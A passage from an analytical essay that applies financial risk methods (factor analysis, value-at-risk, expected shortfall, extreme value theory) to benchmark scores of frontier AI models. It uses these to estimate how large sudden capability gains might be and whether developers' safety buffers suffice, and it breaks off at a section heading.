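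Studies of individual questions find more factors. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits three factors to the questions in six older benchmarks, which roughly correspond to quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions. In *BenchScope* (2026), the first component explains 50.5% of the variance across the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 16.5% across those in BigCodeBench, another programming test. Only the first two components were reproducible across different subsets of models.

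Zhu's study shows that the number of factors also depends on the test an analyst uses. The study examined whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work and tool use, measure anything that general capability doesn't. They did not form a factor of their own in the structural test, where parallel analysis kept only one factor even after an adjustment for release date.

In the predictive test, by contrast, three factors did better than a plain average. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using first their average and then three factors. The average predicted 77% of the variance and the three factors 81%. The improvement was small but clear (the 95% interval excluded zero), and it also held for the other eight benchmarks. It appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but the average predicted better with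 methods based on decision trees.

The disagreement is not very surprising, because a factor can fall well short of the structural test's threshold and still improve predictions a little. With 96 configurations, a second factor needed an eigenvalue of about 1.57 to pass, and the observed value was 0.91. Similarly, a sector effect that hardly matters to the whole stock market matters a lot to a fund that owns only banks. A planner worried mainly about cyberattacks is in a similar position to that fund, and would do well to track tests of hacking ability separately from the general index.

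### Levels are not changes

These studies all correlate score levels across models. A risk desk instead correlates price changes over time, because a price that has risen for ten years will correlate with almost anything else that rose over the same period.

A shared time trend alone can make benchmark scores highly correlated. Suppose twelve benchmarks each rise by one point a quarter for 16 quarters, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. The benchmarks have only the trend in common, yet their levels have an expected correlation of about 0.84, and the first component explains about 85% of the variance, more than in either of the 2026 studies. Their quarterly changes have an expected correlation of zero.

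In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2026) discuss the false factors that appear when analysts apply principal components to nonstationary series. The usual remedy is to difference or detrend each series separately. They instead forecast each series from its own past and look for common factors in the forecast errors. This would suit the study of jumps well, since a jump is a large forecast error and planners want to know whether such errors occur together. But their macroeconomic data go back decades, while many AI benchmarks are useful for only a year or two.

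Some researchers have removed at least part of the trend from AI scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, Krakauer fitted a linear trend in release date to each benchmark's scores and analysed the residuals. Zhu did much the same. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of reasoning tasks, and controlled for each model's number of parameters instead of its release date.

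| Study | Trend removed | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A substantial common factor remains in every case, so the passage of time doesn't fully explain it. The size of the reduction is uncertain, and Zhu's 95% interval runs from an increase of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Kearns also found that the dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the common variance, was largely a proxy for model size, so "general capability" in that sample reflected to a considerable extent the advantage of large models over small ones on most tasks.

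Removing a date trend leaves the difference between each model and a typical model of its time, and much of that is the gap between expensive and cheap models. These differences are still levels, while the planner's question is about changes between successive frontier models. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but notes that the figure depends on which models were tested. METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2 XL from 2019, which almost any benchmark will rank below a model from 2025. A benchmark with only recent models is likely to correlate less with the others.

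*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compares the effective number of dimensions in benchmark scores for all models and for the stronger half. This number is $N^2/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the $N$ benchmarks. It equals 1 if a single factor explains everything and $N$ if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. Twelve benchmarks had about 2.1 effective dimensions over 295 models, but 4.8 over the top 148. Part of this rise is automatic, because choosing models by average score narrows the range of general capability but keeps the differences in their relative strengths. A planner who watches only the frontier makes the same selection, and so should expect benchmarks to agree less than they do across the full leaderboard.

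There is still a link between levels and changes, since each frontier increment is the difference between two models. If both follow the same one-factor equation, with $F$ for the factor, the change on benchmark $i$ is

$$\Delta x_i = b_i (F_{\text{new}} - F_{\text{old}}) + (e_{i,\text{new}} - e_{i,\text{old}})$$

Changes in benchmark scores have the same factor loadings as the levels, but not the same correlation. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a factor with 79% of the variance and specific terms with 21%. For illustration, we can assume that the standard deviation of the factor's steps between frontier models is only 0.3 times its standard deviation across the whole leaderboard. The correlation between changes is then 0.14 if the specific terms of successive models are independent. It is 0.46 if a new model inherits most of its predecessor's strengths and weaknesses, so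 that the specific terms have a correlation of 0.8. None of the factor studies measures the correlation of frontier increments directly, but these examples show that a correlation of 0.79 between levels is compatible with a rather weak correlation between sudden gains.

### Families of models and changing loadings

The noise edge also assumes that the observations are independent, which models are not. Successive versions share data, code and staff, and a leaderboard may list the same model several times at different reasoning settings. If the 156 models studied by Haznitrama and colleagues carried only as much information as 30 independent ones (an assumed figure), the edge would rise from 1.57 to about 2.5. Their factor, at 7.5, would still be far above the edge, but a borderline component such as Claudiness would have much less support.

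Near-duplicates can also affect the estimates. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the complete sample shrank from 96 rows to 89, and the first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. Because removing seven rows changed the share so much, its exact percentage deserves little weight.

The choice of benchmarks matters to a capability scale as the choice of shares matters to a stock index. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on their scale, even though the models hadn't changed. Their set also leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The common factor may hardly appear outside the usual tests. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual puzzle test adapted from human intelligence testing, and the results had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Wang randomly split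 twelve benchmarks into two sets of six 500 times and compared how the sets ranked strong models. The top model differed between the two sets in 92% of the splits. The choice of tests can therefore change which model counts as the frontier, and so the date of a jump.

Loadings also change over time. A share's loading shifts when its company enters a new business, and a risk desk can re-estimate it from a few hundred days of recent data. In AI, loadings shift when developers change what they train for. Reinforcement learning works especially well on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and gains there may not spread evenly to other skills. Developers may also target well-known benchmarks directly.

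Krakauer's data suggest such a shift. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure rests on only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. With four benchmarks and four models, the noise edge is 4, which equals the total variance, so the test cannot separate any factor from noise. The factor's direction changed less. In a set with five benchmarks, the largest shift in the series was 6.4 degrees, when DeepSeek V3 was added, and the weights stayed nearly the same. The evidence that loadings change is therefore suggestive at best, though the mechanism is plausible.

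If loadings do change, a one-factor index can make a narrow gain look general. Suppose six of twelve benchmarks test code or mathematics, all twelve have equal slopes, and a new training method raises those six by one unit of log-odds without changing the others. The best-fitting single capability score rises by about half a unit, which understates the gain in code and mathematics by about half and wrongly implies a gain on the other six benchmarks.

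### When many benchmarks move at once

A rise in the common factor raises many benchmark scores together, so warnings from different benchmarks are not independent. Suppose a planner tracks twelve benchmarks and sets an alarm on each at a level that its quarterly gain has a 5% chance of exceeding. The table compares independent gains with gains that have an assumed correlation of 0.5, under a normal distribution with one common factor.

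| In one quarter | Independent gains | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one alarm | 46% | 27% |
| Six or more alarms | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 55 |

A common factor makes both quiet quarters and quarters in which half the alarms go off more frequent. A planner who assumed independence would treat six simultaneous alarms as practically impossible and have no plan for them. The five alarms after the first also add less confirmation than they seem to, because the same new model and the same movement in the factor probably caused all six.

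How strongly this applies to a sudden gain depends on why the common factor exists. Burnham describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers who improve it raise performance on all of them. In the alternative, a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

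In the deep world, a breakthrough would raise most benchmarks at once, including those nobody had trained for. In the contingent world, steady spending on every skill keeps the levels correlated, but a breakthrough in one kind of training could sharply raise scores in one field and leave the others on trend. A larger budget could still raise scores in every field together. A planner who doesn't know which world this is has to prepare for both a broad jump in the index and a narrow one that the index mostly averages out.

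## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall for capability gains

A planner who expects an occasional broad jump in the ECI still has to decide how large a jump to prepare for. For AI capability, the value-at-risk (VaR) that a risk desk calculates becomes the gain that the frontier should exceed over a set period with a stated small probability. If the VaR for the next quarter is 7 points at a probability of 5%, the frontier should gain more than 7 points in about one quarter out of twenty. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average gain in those exceptional quarters. (The name comes from losses.)

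Let $G$ be the gain over the period, $F$ its distribution function and $\alpha$ the small probability. If $G$ has a continuous distribution,

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = F^{-1}(1-\alpha), \qquad \text{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(1-u)\,du = E[\,G \mid G > \text{VaR}_\alpha\,]$$

Banks usually name the measure after $1-\alpha$, so a 95% VaR is one that the result should exceed 5% of the time.

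*Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) distinguishes VaR, the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases, from ES, the average loss in those cases. The two worst of the imaginary share's ten returns were −3.0% and −0.9%, so its 80% VaR is a loss of 0.9% and its ES is a loss of 1.95%. If the share had fallen by 30% on the sixth day instead of 3%, the VaR would still be 0.9%, but the ES would be 15.45%.

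### Three ways to estimate them

Historical simulation treats past results as the distribution. In Acerbi and Tasche's version, the analyst sorts $n$ past results and takes the worst $w$, where $w$ is $n\alpha$ rounded down. The VaR is the mildest of these $w$ results, and the ES is their average.

Epoch AI's scores give 13 complete calendar quarters from April 2023 to June 2026, with frontier gains of 0, 0, 0, 0.3, 3.5, 6.6, 6.0, 2.0, 2.9, 2.5, 5.1, 3.5 and 3.9 points. At a probability of 20%, $w$ is 2, so the VaR is 6.0 points and the ES is 6.3. At 5%, $13 \times 0.05 = 0.65$, which rounds down to zero, so the method gives no estimate. Twenty quarters would be enough for a 5% estimate, but the VaR and the ES would both equal the largest gain on record. A 1% estimate requires 100 quarters, or 25 years of data.

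Even a record of twenty quarters has only about an 18% chance ($1 - 0.99^{20}$) of containing a one-in-a-hundred quarterly gain. In the other 82% of cases, the largest gain on record is smaller than the true 99% VaR.

An analyst could instead measure the gain over every 91-day window, which gives more than a thousand overlapping results. This adds little information, because the release of o1-mini alone falls into 91 windows, but it removes the dependence on start dates. The largest gain in any window is 7.8 points, from 19 June to 18 September 2024, compared with 6.6 in the best calendar quarter.

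By fitting a distribution, an analyst can estimate gains larger than any in the record. The analyst picks a shape, estimates its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and calculates the quantile. For a normal distribution, $\text{VaR}_\alpha = \mu + z_\alpha \sigma$, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 5% and 2.326 for 1%. Recht (2026) complains in *Unimaginative Uncertainty* that forecasters build nearly all their prediction intervals by assuming a normal distribution and going two standard deviations either side of the mean.

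Monte Carlo simulation suits cases where several sources of uncertainty combine. A planner might randomly draw the number of new models in a quarter, the true improvement in each and the error in its score, then calculate the frontier's gain and repeat this 100,000 times. About 100 simulated quarters will exceed the 99.9% VaR, which is enough to estimate it well under the assumed model. But running more simulations cannot correct a mistake in the assumptions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FAIR, a popular method for pricing cyber risk. Its users often choose thin-tailed inputs and treat them as independent, which can make large losses look rarer than they are.

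Epoch AI publishes something close to a VaR forecast. It resamples the ECI data 500 times, fits the frontier's trend to each sample, and uses a Student t-distribution to account for the scatter of models around each trend line. It then averages the 500 distributions and reports the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The top of that range is a 95% VaR for the score of the next record-setting model. Epoch AI uses the t-distribution because each line is fitted to few models, not because it found fat tails.

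In the version based on data from 1 September 2026, the upper limit was 173.7 for 5 November and 174.1 for 12 November. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was well inside the range. Fable 5.2's score is too close to the limit to say whether it counts as an exceedance, especially since Epoch AI had just changed its scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average.

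### A worked example for one quarter

The illustrative example below uses a mean gain of 3.9 points a quarter, based on an earlier Epoch AI analysis that put the frontier's pace since April 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard deviation over the nine quarters since April 2024 was about 1.6, but such a small sample may well understate the true variation.

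The table compares a normal distribution with a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. Both have the same mean and standard deviation.

| Probability of a larger gain | VaR, normal | VaR, Student t | ES, normal | ES, Student t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 15.7 | 10.6 | 21.7 |

At a 5% tail probability, the choice of distribution hardly matters. The fat-tailed one gives a slightly lower VaR because, with the standard deviation fixed, a few extreme values leave less variation for the rest. At 0.1%, the choice matters more than anything else and changes the VaR by more than five points, or about four months of progress at the mean pace. Someone planning only for the 95% VaR could ignore the shape of the tail and focus on the standard deviation. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3 points increases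 the normal 95% VaR from 7.2 to 8.8.

ES reveals the fat tail earlier. At 1%, the VaRs are half a point apart and the ESs almost three points.

The example gives every quarter the same mean gain, but planners should expect a gain larger than the long-run average after a quiet spell. On 3 September 2026, the frontier was at 162.5, about 2.8 points below Epoch AI's trend, because no model had set a record since June. Epoch AI's upper limit for the next record, if it came on 3 December, was 175.0, a gain of 12.5 points. Of this, 3.5 points are ordinary growth, 2.8 are catching up to the trend, and 6.2 allow for the scatter of models and errors in the trend.

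### Why bank regulators changed measures

In 2016, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace the 99% VaR with the 97.5% ES in its rules on how much capital banks need against trading losses. Under a normal distribution, the two figures are almost equal, at 8.6 points each in the example above. Under the t-distribution, the 97.5% ES is 9.7 and the 99% VaR is 9.1, so the new measure requires more capital when the tail is fat.

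One reason for the change is that VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond it. A trader can sell insurance against a rare disaster and collect the premiums without changing the desk's VaR, as long as the disaster's probability is below the VaR's tail probability. An AI planner who relies on VaR would treat a 1% chance of gaining 9 points and a 1% chance of gaining 40 as the same risk.

The VaR of a combined portfolio can also exceed the sum of its parts' VaRs. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, 1999) lists subadditivity, which rules this out, among the properties a sensible risk measure should have. Acerbi and Tasche give the example of a bank that sets aside capital branch by branch. Without subadditivity, every branch could have enough capital while the bank as a whole has too little.

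*Value at Risk Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* illustrates the failure with loans that rarely default. Two such loans are enough to show it. Suppose each has a 4% chance of losing 100, independently of the other.

| | Loan A | Loan B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of any loss | 4% | 4% | 7.84% |
| 95% VaR | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 95% ES | 80 | 80 | 103.2 |

Each loan loses money less than 5% of the time, so its VaR is zero. The pair loses money more than 5% of the time, so its VaR is 100. The ES of the pair is 103.2, below the 160 obtained by adding the two loans' separate ES values.

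The same problem could arise with AI developers. If two companies each have a 4% chance of a breakthrough worth ten extra points in a given quarter, a 95% VaR calculated for each company leaves out the breakthroughs. But the frontier advances if either company succeeds, which has a 7.84% chance of happening.

ES avoids this because the worst days for the whole portfolio need not be the worst days for each part. Each part's average loss on the portfolio's worst days is therefore at most its average loss on its own worst days. Acerbi and Tasche prove this for samples, and *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* extends the result to any probability distribution.

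Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warn that several definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous distributions but differ for distributions with discrete steps, where some are not subadditive. For example, the average of all losses at or above the VaR is 4 for a single loan, because its VaR is zero and every outcome counts. For the pair it is 102, more than the two loans' separate values combined.

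Researchers disagree about how often VaR fails in this way. *Subadditivity re–examined* finds, by theory and simulation, that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concludes that coherence alone doesn't justify choosing a more complicated measure. This is a fair defence of VaR for a desk holding hundreds of shares, but it helps less with the rare all-or-nothing events that a planner fears from AI. It also doesn't answer the objection that VaR ignores the size of outcomes beyond its threshold.

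### Why expected shortfall is harder to score

Forecasters need a scoring rule that rewards the right answer. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, call a quantity elicitable if some rule gives the correct forecast, and only that forecast, the best expected score. VaR is elicitable. For a 95% VaR forecast $v$ and an actual gain $g$, one suitable penalty is

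$$S(v,g) = \begin{cases} 0.95\,(g-v) & \text{if } g > v \\ 0.05\,(v-g) & \text{if } g \le v \end{cases}$$

Raising the forecast slightly reduces the penalty by 0.95 per point if the gain exceeds the forecast and increases it by 0.05 per point if it doesn't. These effects balance on average when the gain has a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the 95% VaR they actually believe.

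Gneiting proved in 2011 that no such rule exists for ES on its own. To see why, suppose the gain is always 8 points in one possible world, while in another it is 16 points with a probability of 2.5% and zero otherwise. The 95% ES is 8 in both, since the largest 5% of gains in the second world are half sixteens and half zeros. Now suppose a coin toss decides between the worlds. A rule that rewarded the right answer would give 8 the best expected score in each world, and therefore also in the mixture. But the true ES of the mixture is 10, because its top 5% consists of 1.25% sixteens and 3.75% eights.

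Fissler and Ziegel found a way round this. VaR and ES are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions that risk managers can usually meet. Once the VaR is known, the rest of the ES is an ordinary average:

$$\text{ES}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(G-\text{VaR}_\alpha,\,0)\big]$$

*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that analysts can compare expected shortfall (ES) forecasts only jointly with value-at-risk (VaR) forecasts. Variance is similar, since scoring a forecast of the average squared distance from the mean also requires the mean. AI forecasters who want their ES forecasts checked should therefore publish both ES and VaR. Checking them also requires exceedances, which are outcomes beyond the VaR, and a 95% VaR should produce fewer than one on average over 13 quarters.

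### From one quarter to a year

Banks often estimate a one-day VaR and multiply it by the square root of the number of days to cover a longer period. If daily returns are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, their variances add, so the standard deviation over $h$ days is $\sigma\sqrt{h}$. The average daily return is close enough to zero to ignore, so a ten-day VaR is about 3.2 times the one-day VaR.

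Capability gains have a strong upward trend, and the shortcut then fails badly. Doubling the quarterly VaR of 7.2 points gives 14.4 for a year, which is less than the *average* annual gain of 15.6. The trend grows in proportion to time, and only the variation around it grows with the square root:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha(h) = h\mu + z_\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt{h}$$

For four quarters, this gives 22.2 points.

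This estimate still assumes that quarterly gains are independent. If the correlation between successive quarters were 0.5 and halved with each further quarter of separation, the annual 95% VaR would be 25.0. In Epoch AI's 13 quarters, the correlation between successive gains is about 0.55, but most of this comes from the change of pace in 2024. In the nine quarters from April 2024, the correlation is 0.08, though nine quarters are too few to rule out 0.5 or a negative value.

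The change of pace causes a larger error in VaR than any correlation does. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off gain and a trend two to three times as steep. If a planner in mid-2024 had used the older pace of 6 points a year and the same assumed standard deviation, the 95% VaR for the following twelve months would have been 12.6 points, but the frontier gained 17.5.

With the trend treated separately, the model gives a rough estimate of the probability of a large half-year gain. The gain over two quarters has a mean of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 2.8. The probability of gaining more than twelve points is about 7% if the half-year gain is normally distributed, or 4% if it follows the same t-distribution. The probability of gaining more than twenty points is 1 in 120,000 under the normal distribution and 1 in 400 under the t-distribution.

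### Safety buffers as quantile forecasts

AI developers face a version of this problem when they decide how early to act on a dangerous capability. Their safety frameworks commit them to test models for such capabilities and to add safeguards when tests show one is near. Because a model can improve between tests, developers try to leave a margin between the level that triggers action and the level that is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) call this margin a safety buffer in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They found it explicitly in the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and implicitly in OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's next version.

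A buffer implies a probability statement, even if the developer never writes one down. Suppose a model has just tested below the trigger level. If the buffer is $B$ and the developer needs time $h$ to run the next test and install the safeguards, the buffer is large enough at probability $\alpha$ when

$$P(G_h > B) \le \alpha, \quad\text{that is,}\quad B \ge \text{VaR}_\alpha(h)$$

Here $G_h$ is the gain during that time. With the same illustrative numbers, and assuming the danger level lies on the ECI scale, an 8-point buffer fails in about one in 50 quarters under either distribution. When it fails, the gain exceeds the buffer by an average of 0.7 points under the normal distribution and 2.3 points under the t-distribution. A 12-point buffer fails once in 39,000 quarters under the normal distribution and once in 340 under the t-distribution.

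These figures assume that the developer can respond as soon as the next test ends. If installing the safeguards takes another quarter, the mean gain over the whole period is 7.8 points, and an 8-point buffer fails almost half the time. The response time therefore deserves as much attention as the size of the buffer.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that the approach rests on "unjustifiable assumptions". It requires that weaker warning signs exist, that evaluators can measure them, and that they appear well before the dangerous capability does. But the gap between the two may be smaller than the developer thinks, or they may arrive together because the same improvement caused both. In a factor model, the second case would be a jump in the common factor.

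They also argue that tests can only show the least a model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one common type of software flaw. When researchers in Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The buffer must therefore cover hidden capability as well as future gains, and past ECI increments contain no information about hidden capability.

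Engineers in other industries also use margins without a stated probability. Touzet and colleagues describe how nuclear engineers must show that a reactor survives a sudden loss of coolant even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The engineers separately estimate the probabilities of a wide range of accidents. But a reactor's margin is based on physical laws and tested components, and there is no comparable theory for calculating the most an AI model can gain in three months.

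Barnett and Thiergart's criticism is strong against any claim that a buffer makes an accident practically impossible. It is weaker against a buffer meant to fail at most one time in twenty, because past increments are some evidence about gains of that size if the pace of progress hasn't changed and the tests measure the right thing. If the target is one failure in a thousand, though, the choice between a 10-point and a 16-point buffer depends almost entirely on how fat the tail is. A developer who writes the buffer as a VaR must at least state the probability, the response time and the assumed distribution, so others can challenge them.

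## Fat tails and extreme value theory

How fat a tail is depends on how quickly the probability of a gain falls as the gain gets larger. Under a normal distribution it falls faster and faster. Under a power law, doubling the gain always divides its probability by the same number, however large the gain already is:

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}, \qquad x \ge x_{\min}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. A gain twice as large is half as likely with an index of 1 and an eighth as likely with an index of 3. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so analysts usually apply the formula only above some minimum $x_{\min}$. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the fat-tailed choice in the value-at-risk examples, has a tail index of 3.

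The average of $X^p$ is finite only if $\alpha$ is greater than $p$, so the variance is infinite when $\alpha$ is 2 or below, and there is no finite mean when it is 1 or below. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists fitted exponents for a dozen quantities. Converted to tail indices, they include 2.0 for earthquakes, 1.3 for the populations of US cities and 0.8 for the intensity of wars.

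With a tail index of 0.8, the average size of a sample of wars is always finite but never settles down as the sample grows, because eventually one war is larger than all the earlier ones combined. The largest of $n$ observations grows roughly as $n^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index. With ten times as much data, the largest observation is therefore about ten times as large if the index is 1, and about twice as large if it is 3.

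### Two limit theorems

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate the tail of a distribution without knowing the whole distribution. It has two central theorems, one about the largest observation in a block of data and the other about all observations above a high threshold.

Let $M_n$ be the largest of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution $F$. The probability that $M_n$ is at most $x$ is $F(x)^n$, which is little help if $F$ is unknown. But suppose that, after subtracting a suitable constant $b_n$ and dividing by another, $a_n$, the maximum settles into some stable distribution as $n$ grows. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, that distribution must be a generalised extreme value distribution:

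$$G(x) = \exp\left(-\left[1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right), \qquad 1 + \xi\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} > 0$$

Here $\mu$ sets the location, $\sigma$ the scale and $\xi$ the shape. At $\xi = 0$, the formula becomes $\exp(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\sigma})$. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares the result to the central limit theorem, since this is the limiting distribution for maxima, as the normal distribution is for averages. According to *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023), Fisher and Tippett identified the possible limits in 1928, and Gnedenko gave a rigorous proof in 1943.

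If $\xi$ is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution, and $F$ has a power-law tail with index $\alpha = 1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the limit is a Gumbel distribution, as it is when $F$ is normal, exponential or log-normal. If $\xi$ is negative, the limit is a Weibull distribution, and $F$ has a finite upper bound.

Block maxima waste data, since the second-largest value in one block may be larger than the maximum of another. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem uses every observation above a threshold $u$. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the excess $X - u$ approaches a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape $\xi$ and a scale $\beta$ that depends on the threshold:

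$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose that the frontier gains more than 6 ECI points in one quarter out of ten and $\beta$ is 1.5 points. The shape parameter then determines the probability of gaining more than 15 points in a quarter.

| Shape $\xi$ | Tail | Quarters with a gain above 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Ends at 13.5 points | None |
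| 0 | Exponential | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1/3 | Power law, index 3 | 1 in 270 |
| 1 | Power law, index 1 | 1 in 70 |

*The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) explains that both theorems have the same requirement for the shape of $F$. Most textbook distributions meet it, but a few, such as the Poisson, do not. The basic versions also assume independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Extended versions allow some dependence between nearby observations, but a lasting change in the process is a more serious problem.

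Finally, the theorems describe limits, but real blocks and thresholds are finite. Fisher and Tippett already knew that the maxima of normal data approach the Gumbel limit extremely slowly. According to *Tauberian Korevaar* (2022), an intermediate approximation is better than the limit for numerical work on normal data. For normal maxima, this approximation has a slightly negative shape parameter, so someone who fits the formula to a moderately large normal sample may infer an upper bound that the normal distribution doesn't have.

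### Estimating the tail index

The usual estimator for the index of a power-law tail is Hill's. Sort the observations from largest to smallest as $X_{(1)} \ge X_{(2)} \ge \dots$, take the top $k$, and compare each with the next one down, $X_{(k+1)}$:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{X_{(i)}}{X_{(k+1)}}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\hat{\alpha}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

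If ten extreme observations give a tail index estimate of 2, the standard error is $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. That leaves open whether the variance is finite, and even whether the mean is. The square-root formula is an approximation that works best when there are many extremes. For an exact power law, the interval is 0.96 to 3.4, which leaves both questions open too. Reducing the standard error to 0.2 would take a hundred extremes.

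The choice of $k$ adds further error. *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017) points out that using too few observations makes the estimate noisy, while using too many biases it by including ordinary values from outside the tail. In Epoch AI's record of 13 quarterly gains, the top three, measured against the fourth-largest gain of 3.9 points, give an index of 2.4 with a standard error of 1.4. The top eight give an index of 1.4, and the top nine give 0.4 because they are measured against a quarter in which the frontier rose by only 0.3 points. Depending on $k$, the estimated index implies a finite variance, a finite mean with infinite variance, or no finite mean.

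None of these estimates is evidence of a power law, because Hill's formula returns a finite index for any data, including data from a normal distribution. *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) warns that the popular plots of the estimate against $k$ cannot establish that a tail is heavy and can mislead when the tail is light.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, plot 100 draws each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution. All three look roughly straight on logarithmic axes, where a power law forms a straight line, so they are hard to tell apart by eye. They suggest using at least 50 tail observations to estimate the tail index reliably. In their deliberately difficult tests, finding where the tail begins took about 1,000 tail observations. Analysts in finance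 often treat the largest tenth of the data as the tail. By that rule, collecting 50 tail observations from quarterly data on AI progress would take 125 years.

### The tail depends on the unit

Even with enough data, the answer would depend on how the analyst measures capability. Ho and colleagues' fit between their capability score $C$ and METR's time horizon $h$ is

$$h = \exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$$

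Suppose that increments in $C$ have an exponential tail with rate $r$, so that $P(\Delta C > c) = e^{-rc}$. This is a thin tail, and all its moments are finite. An increment of $\Delta C$ multiplies the time horizon by $M = e^{3.69\,\Delta C}$, and the probability that this multiplier exceeds $m$ is

$$P(M > m) = P\left(\Delta C > \frac{\ln m}{3.69}\right) = m^{-r/3.69}$$

The multiplier therefore has a power-law tail with index $r/3.69$. The same model gains have a thin tail on one scale and a fat tail on the other. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) make the same point about epidemics in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. If the growth rate of an infection has an exponential distribution, the number of cases follows a power law.

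The scores that Ho and colleagues list for well-known models give a rough value for $r$. In that list, the record rises eight times from GPT-4 at 1.60 to GPT-5 at 2.65, by 0.07, 0.10, 0.04, 0.35, 0.12, 0.01, 0.22 and 0.14, an average of 0.13. If these steps are exponentially distributed, $r$ is about 7.6 and the multiplier's tail index is about 2.1, close to the infinite-variance boundary of 2. With only eight steps, the 95% interval for the tail index is roughly 0.6 to 3.5. The list also leaves out some record-setting models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a few of these steps combine two smaller ones.

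If the increments are normal instead, the multiplier is log-normal, which is heavily skewed but has a finite mean and variance. If they follow the t-distribution from the earlier examples, the multiplier has no finite mean, because an exponential function grows faster than any power-law tail shrinks.

The choice of scale affects the two risk measures differently. Value-at-risk is a quantile, so it converts directly between scales. At about five ECI points per doubling, the 1% VaR of 9.1 points under the t-distribution corresponds to a 3.5-fold increase in time horizon. Expected shortfall is an average, so it can't be converted this way. Under the same distribution, it is 12 points on the ECI scale but infinite as a multiple of time horizon. A planner should therefore choose a scale before asking whether the tail is fat, preferably one on which equal gains require roughly equal preparation.

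### Step sizes in a public contest

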